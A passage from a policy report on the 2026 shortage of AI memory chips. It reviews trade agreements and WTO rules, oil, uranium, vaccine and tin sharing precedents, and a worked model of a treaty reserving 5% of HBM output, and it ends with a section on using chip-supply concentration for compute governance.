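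In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no evidence that Congress had approved the money or that the department had spent any. The $250 million would cover less than 3% of the cost of Micron's new HBM plant in Hiroshima. The department also hopes to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds, and Bean mentions SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates.

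The State Department's other large project is a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama and cost up to $50 million. It would verify shipments electronically and let trusted ones through faster. Bean points out that such tracking could also help enforce export controls on AI chips. That would make it easier to keep accelerators out of some countries, but it would not increase the supply.

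The firmest commitments on memory in 2026 came from companies, in July deals between SK Group and customers such as Nvidia. Semafor's *AI memory shortage puts pressure on governments to act* (2026) reports that governments were still asking for memory individually that month, in what SK's chairman called "near-chaotic lobbying".

### Coordinating body or show of loyalty?

Bean makes the best case for Pax Silica, arguing that no country, not even the United States, can build the AI supply chain alone. A short declaration with separate bilateral deals lets Washington work with each partner on what it does well, such as minerals, chipmaking or logistics. Bean thinks no other group of governments is better placed to do this.

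Pax Silica's strongest point on memory is its membership. In April, Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats (2026) counted the absence of the Netherlands and Taiwan as a weakness. The Netherlands has since signed, and Taiwan has endorsed the declaration in a joint statement with the United States, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. The group now includes, or works with, every government outside China that has a large HBM plant, ASML's lithography machines or TSMC's packaging lines on its territory. Those governments could promise not to restrict memory exports to one another. They would give up little by doing so at present, but they haven't made that promise.

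Critics think governments join Pax Silica mainly to show that they side with Washington. CEPA's *Pax Silica* finds the group's membership criteria unclear and its commitments vague. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts nine founders, including the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, while ITIF counts seven. Bean reports complaints that the group is unfocused, centers on the United States and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

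Paraguay's accession fits the critics' description fairly well. President Santiago Peña presented it as one of the results of a visit to Washington, and at about the same time the American company Crusoe Energy agreed to build a data centre in Paraguay with a local partner. Paraguay can offer a lot of cheap electricity from its dams, but Peña's claim that the country had gone from consuming technology to producing it was at best premature.

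The declaration lists "frontier foundation models" among the technologies on which members should cooperate. But in June 2026, the month of the second summit, Washington's order to Anthropic cut allied companies and governments off from two such models. South Korea also faced tariff threats despite its membership. On the evidence so far, the critics are right that signing the declaration gives a state little protection in a dispute with Washington.

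That could change if the working groups produce results. Bean argues that countries will turn to less secure AI, mainly China's, if partnership brings them no clear benefits, which gives the United States a reason to provide them. Byrappa and colleagues add that Washington has to convince investors that its policy will last. This matters especially for memory because a factory approved today would open under the next American president.

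### The Indo-Pacific agreement and the Chip 4 talks

The Indo-Pacific Economic Framework's supply chain agreement has more legal weight than Pax Silica. The United States, Japan, South Korea, India and ten other countries signed it in November 2023, and it took effect in February 2024. Members must identify the sectors and goods that are critical to them, and they have set up a semiconductor team.

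The agreement also created a Crisis Response Network, with South Korea as its first chair. A member that faces a serious disruption can call an emergency meeting. The others can then help it find new suppliers or shipping routes, buy goods jointly with it, or encourage their own companies to produce more.

If Malaysia, which is a member, couldn't get accelerators for its national AI programme, it could call a meeting and put its problem directly to the governments of South Korea, Japan and the United States. That is useful, and a small country might struggle to arrange it any other way. But the other members decide for themselves what help to give, and the agreement has no panel to hear a complaint if they do nothing. The network also suits a sudden shock, such as an earthquake or a closed port, better than a shortage that affects every member at once.

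An earlier group was closer to the HBM industry. In 2022 the United States proposed regular talks with South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, which the press called Chip 4. The four host nearly all HBM production outside China and most of the advanced packaging. South Korea hesitated because China bought most of its chip exports at the time. Senior officials from the four met by video in February 2023 to discuss supply chain resilience, but they never announced any agreement on production or supply.

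### South Korea's agreements with the United States, the EU and Japan

South Korea has binding trade agreements with the United States and the EU. In each, the two sides promise not to restrict exports to one another, and a panel can rule on complaints. Each agreement also bans export taxes, which world trade law otherwise permits. If Seoul stopped Samsung from selling HBM to a European accelerator designer, the EU would have a good case.

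Under the American agreement, though, a panel must accept either government's claim that it acted to protect its essential security. Washington and Seoul can therefore restrict exports to each other with little fear of losing a case.

The more recent agreements are looser. In 2022 South Korea and the EU formed a digital partnership that covers cooperation on semiconductors. In a 2025 memorandum, which Seoul regards as not legally binding, South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States. The memorandum allows investment in chip factories but does not promise any chips. *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026), from AMRO, a research organisation for East and Southeast Asian economies, lists American technology controls and possible tariffs among the rising risks for Korean chipmakers. These risks help explain why Seoul has bargained mainly over access to the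 American market and hardly at all over who gets its memory.

South Korea has no bilateral trade agreement with Japan, but both belong to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement among 15 Asian and Pacific countries that also restricts export bans. China is a member too, so South Korea owes China and Japan the same treatment under the agreement. This did not help China in 2024, because the ban on HBM came from the United States.

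In August 2023 the leaders of the United States, Japan and South Korea agreed to test an early-warning system for supply disruptions. A warning would let a government place its orders sooner, but would not entitle it to anyone else's supply.

### The ban on export restrictions

Nearly all of these governments must also follow the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty at the centre of the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO members include South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, the United States, the Netherlands and China. Article XI forbids members to restrict exports to one another through quotas, licences or similar measures. It allows export taxes, so South Korea could tax HBM exports to countries with which it has no agreement against such taxes.

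Article XI lets a government temporarily restrict exports "to prevent or relieve critical shortages" of food or other products essential to its own country. The WTO's Appellate Body interpreted this exception narrowly in 2012, in a case that the United States, the EU and Mexico brought against Chinese limits on raw material exports. For about a decade, China had restricted exports of a type of bauxite used to line furnaces. The Appellate Body held that the exception covers only measures that last for a limited time and shortages that have become decisive.

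South Korea would find it hard to use the exception for HBM. Its AI companies need the memory, but the country exports most of what it makes, and reserving a small part would meet their needs. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, and a five-year restriction would be hard to justify as temporary. If Seoul did restrict exports on these grounds, Article XIII would require it to treat all foreign destinations alike, so it couldn't exempt the United States while restricting exports to Europe.

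A country that wins a WTO case against an export ban may still gain nothing. In 2022 a WTO panel ruled that Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore broke WTO rules and rejected Indonesia's claim that it faced a critical shortage. Indonesia appealed and kept the ban. The United States has blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since the end of 2019, so an appeal can leave a ruling without effect indefinitely. Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States isn't one of them.

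Even a working WTO dispute system would be too slow, because a case usually takes more than a year. The losing government then only has to change its policy, not compensate for the harm already done. If it refuses to comply, the winner may raise tariffs on the loser's goods, but raising tariffs on Korean cars, for example, wouldn't get a country any accelerators. When Italy used new EU rules to stop 250,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine from going to Australia in March 2021, Australia asked the European Commission to review the decision and did not go to the WTO.

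### An equitable share

Article XX(j) of the GATT looks more promising for a country struggling to buy memory. It lets governments take measures the agreement would otherwise prohibit to obtain or distribute products in short supply, provided they respect the principle that all members "are entitled to an equitable share of the international supply". The drafters had the shortages after the Second World War in mind and planned to review the clause by 1960, but the members kept it.

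HBM would probably qualify as a product in short supply. In a 2016 case about Indian solar cells, the Appellate Body explained that a product is in short supply when supply from all sources, including imports, falls short of demand. India failed this test because it could import plenty of solar cells. Customers are asking SK hynix for more than twice as much HBM as it can make, so a government should be able to meet the test in 2026.

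But the clause works only as a defence. A government can cite it to justify trade restrictions it already has in place, and must share supplies fairly if it does. A country without HBM can't use the clause to demand some from South Korea while South Korea isn't restricting trade.

No WTO ruling has settled what an equitable share is, either. Dividing HBM by population would give India more than a sixth of the supply, while dividing it by past purchases would give India almost none, because four American companies used over 90% of the supply in 2025. Any government that wanted to share out memory under this clause would have to choose a formula and defend it.

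### The security exception

Article XXI of the GATT lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security in circumstances such as war or another emergency in international relations. The exception also covers trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. The United States maintains that each government judges for itself whether its actions qualify, and that the WTO should not review the decision.

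WTO panels have reviewed governments' claims that national security justifies their trade restrictions. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's restrictions on goods from Ukraine passing through its territory, but only after examining whether an emergency existed. In 2022 panels rejected the security argument for American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States dismissed those rulings and kept its tariffs.

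China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States answered that they were a matter of national security. The case had not reached a panel two years later, when the United States also banned HBM sales to China. A panel might well accept that advanced memory for AI has military uses. Even if it ruled against the United States, China would have no practical way of making the United States comply.

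### Why these rules don't reach the memory makers

The GATT applies to what governments do. When SK hynix sells Nvidia most of its HBM4 and tells a smaller customer to wait, no government has restricted exports, so none has broken Article XI. Trade law therefore does not cover the main problem for most countries, which is a long wait while the makers serve larger customers.

The boundary is less clear when a government pressures companies privately. After a 1986 deal with the United States, Japan's trade ministry asked Japanese chipmakers not to export below cost and monitored their costs and prices, but issued no formal ban. The European Community complained, and in 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had restricted exports, because the companies had good reason to follow the request and the system depended on the government's involvement. The panel also counted delays of up to three months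 in granting export licences as a restriction.

By that reasoning, a government could break Article XI by pressing Samsung to keep HBM for favoured countries. A law that reserved some memory for Korean chip designers might also be open to challenge, because the makers couldn't export what they had to sell at home. Reserving one day's output a year would affect only about 0.3% of the total, though, which is hardly enough to justify a lawsuit.

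Competition law does apply to companies, but it gives a new customer little protection. During the oil crisis of 1973, BP cut deliveries to a Dutch buying group much more than deliveries to its regular customers. The European Commission ruled that BP had abused its position. In 1978 the European Court of Justice overturned the decision, because the group had been only an occasional customer and BP was allowed to put its regular customers first. A government that tried to buy HBM for the first time in 2026 would be in much the same situation as the Dutch group.

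Only customers with contracts have an enforceable right to memory. A cloud company with a long-term agreement can sue if SK hynix fails to deliver, unless the contract excuses the failure, for example because a government has banned the sale. No state has a comparable right under any of the instruments below.

| Instrument | Binding | Covers memory | Allocation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, 2025 | no | as part of semiconductors | none | none |
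| AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | no | as part of semiconductors | none | none |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | no | as a technology to protect | none | none |
| Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement, 2023 | yes, but help is voluntary | if a member treats chips as critical | joint purchases possible | emergency meeting |
| Chip 4 talks, from 2022 | no agreement | yes | none | none |
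| US–South Korea investment memorandum, 2025 | no, according to Seoul | chip factories, not their output | none | Washington can raise tariffs |
| South Korea's trade agreements with the US and the EU | yes | like other goods | none | panel ruling |
| GATT Article XI | yes | like other goods | temporary export limits in a critical shortage | WTO ruling, then tariffs |
| GATT Article XX(j) | only as a condition on governments that use it | if in short supply | allowed, in equitable shares | WTO ruling if a government misuses it |
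| GATT Article XXI | no duty, only an exception | if security is at stake | lets a government cut off supply | WTO review, which Washington rejects |

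## Could a treaty share out scarce memory?

No existing agreement gives a state a right to HBM, but governments could negotiate one that does. They have made arrangements to share oil, uranium and vaccines, and to manage trade in memory chips and tin. Judging by how those turned out, a memory treaty could secure modest quantities for its members if South Korea and the United States joined. Without them, it could do little about supply.

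### The oil-sharing system of 1974

In late 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands. Sixteen oil-importing countries responded the next year by founding the International Energy Agency (IEA). Their treaty, now in force as the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), requires each member to hold oil stocks and sets out who gets how much in an emergency.

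A member's stocks must cover 90 days of net imports. If the group's supply falls by at least 7% of its normal consumption, every member has to cut its own consumption by 7%. If the fall reaches 12%, the cut rises to 10%. Each member then has a supply right:

supply right = permitted consumption − the member's share of the stock release

Suppose the group normally uses 100 units of oil a day and its supply drops to 90. After the 7% cut the members may use 93, so 3 units have to come from stocks. A country that normally uses 20 units may use 18.6. If it has to hold a quarter of the group's stocks, it releases 0.75 units and has a right to 17.85 from production and imports. If only 15 arrive, the other members owe it 2.85.

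The IEA's founders tried to keep politics out of the decision to start sharing. The agency's staff determine whether the shortage has reached the threshold, and sharing begins within 24 days unless a large majority of members votes against it. According to the IEA's official history, even the United States could not block sharing alone. The treaty has no formal penalties, but a member that neglects its stocks gets no extra oil, because the formula assumes that every member has kept them.

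IEA members never used the sharing rules in the agency's first two decades. When the Iranian revolution disrupted supply in 1979, some members lost more than 7% of their oil supply, which could have triggered sharing for those countries. The governing board instead asked the whole group to reduce demand by about 5%, without legal obligation or national targets. According to the IEA's history, this made the decision much less effective. In 1980 the agency's director wrote to members that ordinary market fluctuations should not trigger the sharing system.

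The members have had more success with joint releases of stocks, of which the IEA counts six. In March 2026, after war had blocked most oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, 32 members promised to release a record 400 million barrels. By mid-October, seven months later, they had released about 330 million and expected to exceed the total, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). In April the agency's head, Fatih Birol, complained that hoarding was weakening the effect of the release, as VnEconomy's *IEA cảnh báo các quốc gia về việc tích trữ nhiên liệu* reported. The United States was contributing more than any other member, yet its stocks were 5% higher than a year earlier.

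The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes the system as unsuitable for influencing prices or managing supply over the long term. The HBM shortage is long-term, with output growing but demand growing faster. No country except China is known to have lost 7% of its usual supply, so a trigger copied from the oil treaty would not have started any sharing in 2026.

### Memory chips and uranium

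The best-known government agreement on memory chips is the 1986 deal between the United States and Japan, made when Japanese companies produced most of the world's DRAM. Its limits on below-cost exports led to the GATT ruling. In a confidential letter, Japan also acknowledged that the United States expected foreign companies to win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years.

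Washington soon decided that Japan was not keeping the agreement, and in April 1987 it put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. Foreign companies did eventually pass the 20% share that governments had set for them in a private chip market, at the end of 1992, after a follow-up agreement. But DRAM became scarce and expensive in 1988, partly because Japan's trade ministry had pressed companies to hold back production. American computer makers had to pay more, and so did buyers in other countries, which had no say in the agreement.

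Washington is negotiating over quantities of chips again. Under its 2026 deal with Taiwan, a company that builds a plant in the United States may import chips free of tariffs, up to 2.5 times the plant's capacity during construction and 1.5 times afterwards. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Planned U.S. chip tariffs to tie exemptions to local production* reports that Washington is expected to seek similar terms from South Korea. These quotas are evidence that governments and chipmakers can agree on numbers, though they don't reserve chips for anyone.

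Europe has had an agency with much stronger powers since 1960. The Euratom Treaty gives the Euratom Supply Agency first claim on nuclear material produced in the member states and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. In practice, power companies negotiate their own contracts and the agency signs them, but it can refuse. In the 1990s it barred a German power company from filling a contract with uranium from the former Soviet Union, because the EU wanted to limit its dependence on that source. The European courts upheld the decision. Uranium has usually been plentiful, so the agency has had little practice in choosing between competing customers.

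The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took a simpler approach with its fuel bank in Kazakhstan. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run one large reactor for about three years, and donors paid about $150 million for it. A state can buy from the bank at market prices if a political dispute has cut off its supply, it can't find another seller, and it has accepted the IAEA's inspections. No state has used the bank since it received its uranium in 2019. The bank may still have discouraged suppliers from cutting states off, but nobody can measure that.

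### Vaccines and tin

COVAX was the largest recent attempt to share a scarce product worldwide. The World Health Organization and its partners set it up in 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines for rich and poor countries together. Each country would receive doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20% of its people.

COVAX planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022. Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had much money, so their orders came first. COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged there in spring 2021, the government stopped vaccine exports for most of the year. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered almost two billion doses, many of them after the worst of the shortage.

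The International Tin Council had the opposite problem of too much supply. From 1956 its members, which included producing and consuming countries, tried to keep the price of tin within a band. A manager bought tin when the price fell towards the floor and sold it when the price neared the ceiling, and the council could also limit exports. High prices encouraged production in Brazil, which was not a member, and led manufacturers to use less tin. The manager kept buying with borrowed money until October 1985, when the council owed about £900 million and could no longer pay. The price of tin fell by about half. British courts held that the member governments were not liable for the debts, and creditors eventually settled for about a fifth of what they were owed.

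### Why memory is harder to share than oil

Much of the world's HBM comes from one country, and the makers sell most of it under private multi-year contracts. HBM becomes outdated quickly, each stack may fit only certain processors, and the buyers are rivals in AI. The table shows how well each of the six arrangements fits these features.

| Arrangement | Few producing countries | Long private contracts | Rapid ageing | Made for particular chips | Rivalry among buyers |
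|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | partly, members' companies handled much of the oil | yes, companies could redirect cargoes | no, it relies on stocks | no, it needs interchangeable oil | partly, through a fixed formula |
| US–Japan agreement | yes, the producing state signed | yes, a ministry guided companies | yes, it needs no stocks | yes, it set a share of all sales | no, only one buyer state signed |
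| Euratom agency | no, Europe imports most uranium | yes, it signs the contracts | yes, it needs no stocks | yes, users choose their own fuel | yes, users have equal access |
| IAEA fuel bank | yes, for a short cut-off | yes, it leaves them alone | no, it relies on stocks | partly, uranium still has to become fuel rods | yes, if few states need it at once |
| COVAX | no, India stopped exports | no, earlier contracts came first | partly, some doses expired | partly, vaccines needed different storage | no, rich states also bought separately |
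| Tin Council | no, Brazil stayed outside | partly, it worked through the open market | no, it relied on stocks | no, it needed interchangeable metal | partly, within the price band |

Countries could not keep a large common stock of HBM because it ages, and even a small one would be awkward because stacks have to fit particular processors. The IAEA can store uranium in a form that suits many reactors because fuel makers shape it later, but HBM has no such intermediate form.

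For older chips, governments could get around this by agreeing on common designs. *An "Open Foundational" Chip Design Standard and Buyers' Group* (Newkirk, 2025) proposes an open design standard and a group of buyers to build an American reserve of microelectronics. Makers of the most advanced accelerators compete on their designs, so they are unlikely to accept one standard.

The Euratom agency's first claim and the Japanese market target come closest to a scheme that could work for HBM, because neither requires a stockpile. A treaty could combine them by giving member states an option to buy a fixed share of each year's output through ordinary contracts.

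### What an agreement would need

The members would need a right to finished accelerators, since most of them can't use memory stacks on their own. The memory makers could send the reserved stacks to Nvidia, AMD or another designer, which would have to deliver a matching number of accelerators to the members. South Korea and the United States would therefore have to join, and so would Japan, because of Micron's plant there. Taiwan would have to take part in some form, because TSMC packages the chips and could otherwise become a new bottleneck.

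A standing reserve would not need a trigger. Members would have to claim their accelerators before the makers begin their yearly talks with customers. In 2026, that meant by spring for delivery in 2027. Unclaimed accelerators would go back to the market. An emergency rule could cover earthquakes and export bans. The rule should measure a member's losses against orders on which the member has already paid deposits, because buyers tend to inflate their requests.

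The treaty would also have to specify whose supply shrinks. The four large American designers took over 90% of HBM in 2025. If the makers took a reserve of 5% of total output from the remainder, start-ups and countries outside the treaty would lose more than half their supply, while Nvidia and the other three would lose nothing. Every customer should give up the same percentage.

Treaty members should expect to pay the market price. The IEA at first wanted companies to sell shared oil at long-term contract prices without "abnormal profits". In 1983 it moved towards market prices, because by then governments and companies could hardly imagine anyone sending oil to a buyer who paid less than others. Since 1994 the buyer and seller have negotiated the price. A memory treaty could use the price ranges that SK hynix already offers in long-term agreements.

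Checking deliveries would be fairly easy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals for international limits on AI depend on tools, such as meters inside chips, that are not yet reliable enough. A sharing agreement could instead rely on records from the memory makers, TSMC and the designers, with staff comparing the counts at each step. American rules already require some HBM sellers to make such a comparison. The IEA built its system on confidential reports from about forty oil companies, which handled some 70% of international supply. Washington would probably also insist on inspections in the receiving countries, to make sure nobody had resold the accelerators to China.

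Competition law could be a bigger obstacle. Three memory makers with a history of price-fixing would send sales data to the same office and discuss volumes there. The oil companies insisted on legal protection before they would take part fully in the IEA's work. Congress gave them a defence against antitrust lawsuits in 1975, and the European Commission granted a formal exemption in 1983. The US attorney general can revoke an approved agreement at any time, according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 6272*. Congress also had to renew the American defence every few years, and it nearly expired during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. A memory treaty would need similar protection in at least the United States, South Korea, Japan and the EU, preferably without an expiry date.

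Members would also need a way to enforce their rights. The simplest would be for each state to sign a commercial contract with the supplier, backed by arbitration, as the IEA arranged for oil in 1980. The state could then claim damages if the supplier failed to deliver. But a contract usually excuses the supplier when its government forbids the sale, so the treaty would have to bar governments from doing so.

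### Dividing 5% of a year's output

As an illustration, suppose that South Korea, the United States and Japan agree to reserve 5% of the three makers' yearly output for a group of states. At the 2026 output of about 3,750 PB, the reserve is:

3,750 PB × 5% = 187.5 PB

187.5 million GB ÷ 288 GB per accelerator ≈ 651,000 accelerators

The states that may draw on it are the EU, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The table divides the accelerators by population and then by GDP, using rounded 2025 figures.

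| Member | Population | GDP | Accelerators by population | Accelerators by GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 450 million | $21 trillion | 135,000 | 365,000 |
| India | 1,460 million | $4.1 trillion | 438,000 | 71,000 |
| Japan | 123 million | $4.3 trillion | 37,000 | 75,000 |
| United Kingdom | 69 million | $4.0 trillion | 21,000 | 69,000 |
| Canada | 41 million | $2.3 trillion | 12,000 | 40,000 |
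| Australia | 27 million | $1.8 trillion | 8,000 | 31,000 |

Canada, a middle-sized member, would get about 12,000 accelerators a year under the first rule and 40,000 under the second. Even 12,000 would be useful, since that many B300s, running at a third of their peak speed, could repeat the training of Llama 3 70B in about four days. But 12,000 is only about 2% of the number in Colossus 2, so Canada would still be far from frontier training.

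The choice of rule matters most to India, whose share is six times as large by population as by GDP. Neither rule is clearly fair. Dividing by population treats people equally, but India would have to spend $13 billion to $22 billion a year, including data centres, to use its whole share. Dividing by GDP follows ability to pay and gives the most to countries that could already buy accelerators. The IEA divides its stock releases roughly by consumption (IEA, 2013), which for accelerators would favour the countries that already have the most. The members could average the population and GDP shares, which would give Canada about 26,000 accelerators and India about 255,000.

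Canada would have to spend $1.2 billion to $2 billion a year for 40,000 accelerators. In 2024 it budgeted C$2 billion, about $1.5 billion, for AI computing over five years. Some members would probably leave part of their share unclaimed, and the reserve would then take less memory from the makers' other customers.

The group could also keep the 651,000 accelerators in one place, which would be more than Colossus 2 has. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposed that the US government, its allies and Western AI companies jointly build very large clusters for frontier training. With a reserve of HBM, such a project could get its chips without waiting in the queue. The members would have to agree on where to build the clusters, who could use them and who would own the models, which might be harder than dividing the chips.

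### What the producers would gain

At the roughly $31 per gigabyte that TrendForce expects for 2027, the reserve would be worth $5.8 billion a year. That is small compared with the makers' profits, so they would want more than the revenue.

Governments could offer the memory makers steady orders. Samsung and SK hynix now depend on continued spending on AI, and Hsiao (2026), in *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand*, reports that the industry has discussed supporting AI customers financially to protect future orders. That would expose the makers to their customers' losses. Government budgets don't depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI in the same way. Kwon Seok-joon, a chemical engineering professor quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *'No permanent friends'*, advises the Korean makers to find more customers for custom HBM outside Nvidia. A treaty could help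 with this if its members bought accelerators from several designers.

Members could promise to keep buying in a glut at a minimum price. Suppose the minimum is $15 per gigabyte and the market price falls to $7. The members would then overpay by:

187.5 million GB × $8 = $1.5 billion a year

This is a real cost, but it is limited because these members would owe money only on their own 5%, whereas the Tin Council had to defend the price of all the tin on the market.

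Advance payments could also help pay for new factories. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* puts the cost of a new memory factory at $15 billion to $20 billion. Five years of orders at the 2027 price would bring in $29 billion, but most of that would be needed to make the memory. The makers don't need the money now, but it would be more attractive in a downturn, when lenders become cautious.

For Seoul, the best argument for a treaty is probably that it would offer protection from pressure by other governments. SK chairman Chey Tae-won warned in July that sustained high prices would shrink the market and could bring the kind of geopolitical retaliation that other Asian exporters have faced, according to Moon. With a treaty, the Korean government could point to a published formula when another government asked for special treatment. But it would also become responsible for the result. Governments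 now mostly complain to the companies, but under a treaty, any member that received too few accelerators would complain to Seoul.

### Why they might refuse

Long-term agreements with large companies already give the makers much of what a treaty would offer, including deposits and price ranges, without inspections or diplomacy. SEMI, an industry association whose members include all three makers, opposes government intervention but told the White House in July 2026 that it supports long-term purchase contracts, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. A treaty that worked only through such contracts would be easier for the industry to accept than one that set prices.

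The three makers have no commercial reason to sell below the market price. A 20% discount on the whole reserve would cost them about $1.2 billion a year, less than two days of SK hynix's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. They could afford it, but other customers would then ask for the same terms. Richer members could instead give poorer members money to pay the full price.

A discount would also make it more tempting to break the agreement. Suppose the treaty fixes the price at $31 per gigabyte, and that the members' promise to buy in a glut is worth $1.5 billion a year for three years, or $4.5 billion. If outside buyers offer a higher price during a shortage, the makers gain by breaking the treaty when:

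187.5 million GB × (outside price − $31) > $4.5 billion

That happens at about $55, 1.8 times the treaty price. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM roughly tripled in the first half of 2026, so such a jump is quite possible. If the treaty price moves with the market, the makers have much less to gain from selling elsewhere. The calculation leaves out harm to a maker's reputation and any damages it would have to pay, both of which would help keep it in the agreement.

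Governments have other reasons to break promises in a crisis, as India did with vaccines. IEA members were also reluctant to share oil. During the 1990 Gulf crisis, the *Oil & Gas Journal* editorial *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990) predicted that Japan and Germany would probably balk if the IEA asked them to share. A memory shortage is less frightening than a shortage of vaccines or fuel, so a promise to share is easier to keep. But the rivalry is sharper, because a government that sees AI as decisive for its security may not want to help even an ally catch up.

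The United States would be the hardest member to hold to the treaty. Its order to Anthropic in June 2026 gave allies no warning, and American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. A treaty could require Washington to approve licences for the reserved accelerators in advance and to give a year's notice before withdrawing. That would protect orders already in production, though a determined president could still stop a shipment.

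South Korea has some influence of its own. The MIT Center for International Studies argues that Washington can't slow China's progress much without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment. Seoul could therefore ask for a supply agreement or limits on tariffs in return for helping with export controls. So far it has used its position mainly in talks on tariffs and investment.

### A treaty among buyers only

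Buyers could start a treaty without the producers, as oil importers did in 1974. Several recent proposals take this approach to other goods. The Hoover Institution's *A Multilateral Commercial Stockpile for Critical Minerals* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies buy minerals in normal times and release them when China disrupts supply. The Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* proposes that the EU prepare a list of retaliatory measures against countries that restrict its access to chips, agree in advance on what would trigger them, and set up a fund for companies that suffer losses.

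A buyers' group that included the Netherlands and Japan could deter a deliberate ban by threatening to withhold the machines that HBM factories need. But this threat would be a poor answer to an ordinary shortage, because carrying it out would reduce the supply of memory further.

A shared stockpile looks less promising. The Indo-Pacific countries considered an emergency stockpile of chips in 2022, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US-led Indo-Pacific nations to consider emergency chip stockpile* (2022), but their 2023 agreement set up only a crisis network. CETEx's *Critical Stocks Critical Stakes* (2025), which is about minerals, warns that countries may fail to agree on joint stocks when their main aim is industrial competitiveness or national security, because the benefits are uneven. Both aims are important in AI.

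Buyers could more usefully share computing time. Oil has to travel by ship, but a country cut off from new accelerators can use machines abroad within days. If the EU's seven planned gigafactories opened with 700,000 accelerators, lending 5% of their time would give a partner the equivalent of 35,000, nearly as many as Canada would receive in a year under the GDP rule. The scheme could follow the IEA's rule for a single country, under which the affected state absorbs the first 7% of its loss and the others cover the rest. Washington could still forbid such sharing in the accelerators' export licences.

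The buyers' main weakness is that they don't control the suppliers. The IEA's founders, by contrast, included the home countries of several of the largest oil companies, and some members produced a lot of oil. A group without South Korea and the United States would have no authority over Nvidia or the headquarters of any of the three memory makers. Japan could regulate exports from Micron's plant there, but it could not order Nvidia to supply the group with accelerators.

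### Bringing in Seoul and Washington

A treaty with both governments could reserve real supply, but in practice it would give Washington a veto. The nearest precedent for an American supply guarantee is a 1979 promise to one ally, in which the United States agreed to sell oil to Israel under the IEA's formula if Israel could not buy enough elsewhere. Washington might accept a similar promise of accelerators to a few close allies more easily than a treaty with dozens of members, but such a promise would leave out the countries with the least influence.

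American proposals lean towards clubs that exclude rivals. Kilcrease and Gertz, of the Center for a New American Security, suggested a "chips club" in 2026 that would use common tariffs to favour older types of chips made in member countries. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let members withhold the best chips from states that refused to regulate AI. Such a club could guarantee its members access, which would give smaller states a reason to accept its rules.

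South Korea could also join the buyers without the United States. Korean designers such as Rebellions could combine their own processors with reserved Korean memory, and Seoul would gain customers for an industry it is trying to build. These accelerators are much less established than Nvidia's, and Washington might still restrict them, since the factories that make them use American machines. But reserving even 0.5% of the world's output of high-bandwidth memory would supply about 65,000 accelerators with 288 GB each, far more than Korean designers have sold.

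A wider treaty would be easier to negotiate when a glut is approaching than during the present shortage. The makers can now sell all their output without government help, but by 2029 they may be leaving some clean rooms empty until demand recovers. If governments committed to buying 5% of output in 2029 and 2030, the makers might equip some of those clean rooms earlier, and part of the reserve would come from memory that nobody would otherwise have made.

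## Could the same concentration be used to enforce limits on advanced AI?

A government that wants sovereign AI has reason to see its dependence on three memory makers as a weakness, but researchers who want governments to be able to slow or stop dangerous AI development see the same concentration as an advantage, because inspectors would have only a few factories to watch. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls the concentrated chip supply chain "a governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, whose researchers think that AI far more capable than people could wipe out humanity.

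### The case for governing computing power

The standard version of the argument comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Developing AI takes data, algorithms and computing power, as well as skilled people. Once someone has published a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make computing power easier to govern:

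- It is detectable, because large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings that can use dozens of megawatts.
- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed and memory.
- Its supply is concentrated, because few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines needed to produce them.

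Governments could use these properties to see who is building powerful AI, direct computing power to useful projects and enforce rules. They would have to act before or during training. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 accelerators to train but only a few to run, so a finished model is much harder to control.

Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which policies would be desirable. They warned that control over computing power could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they expected some countries to respond by building separate supply chains.

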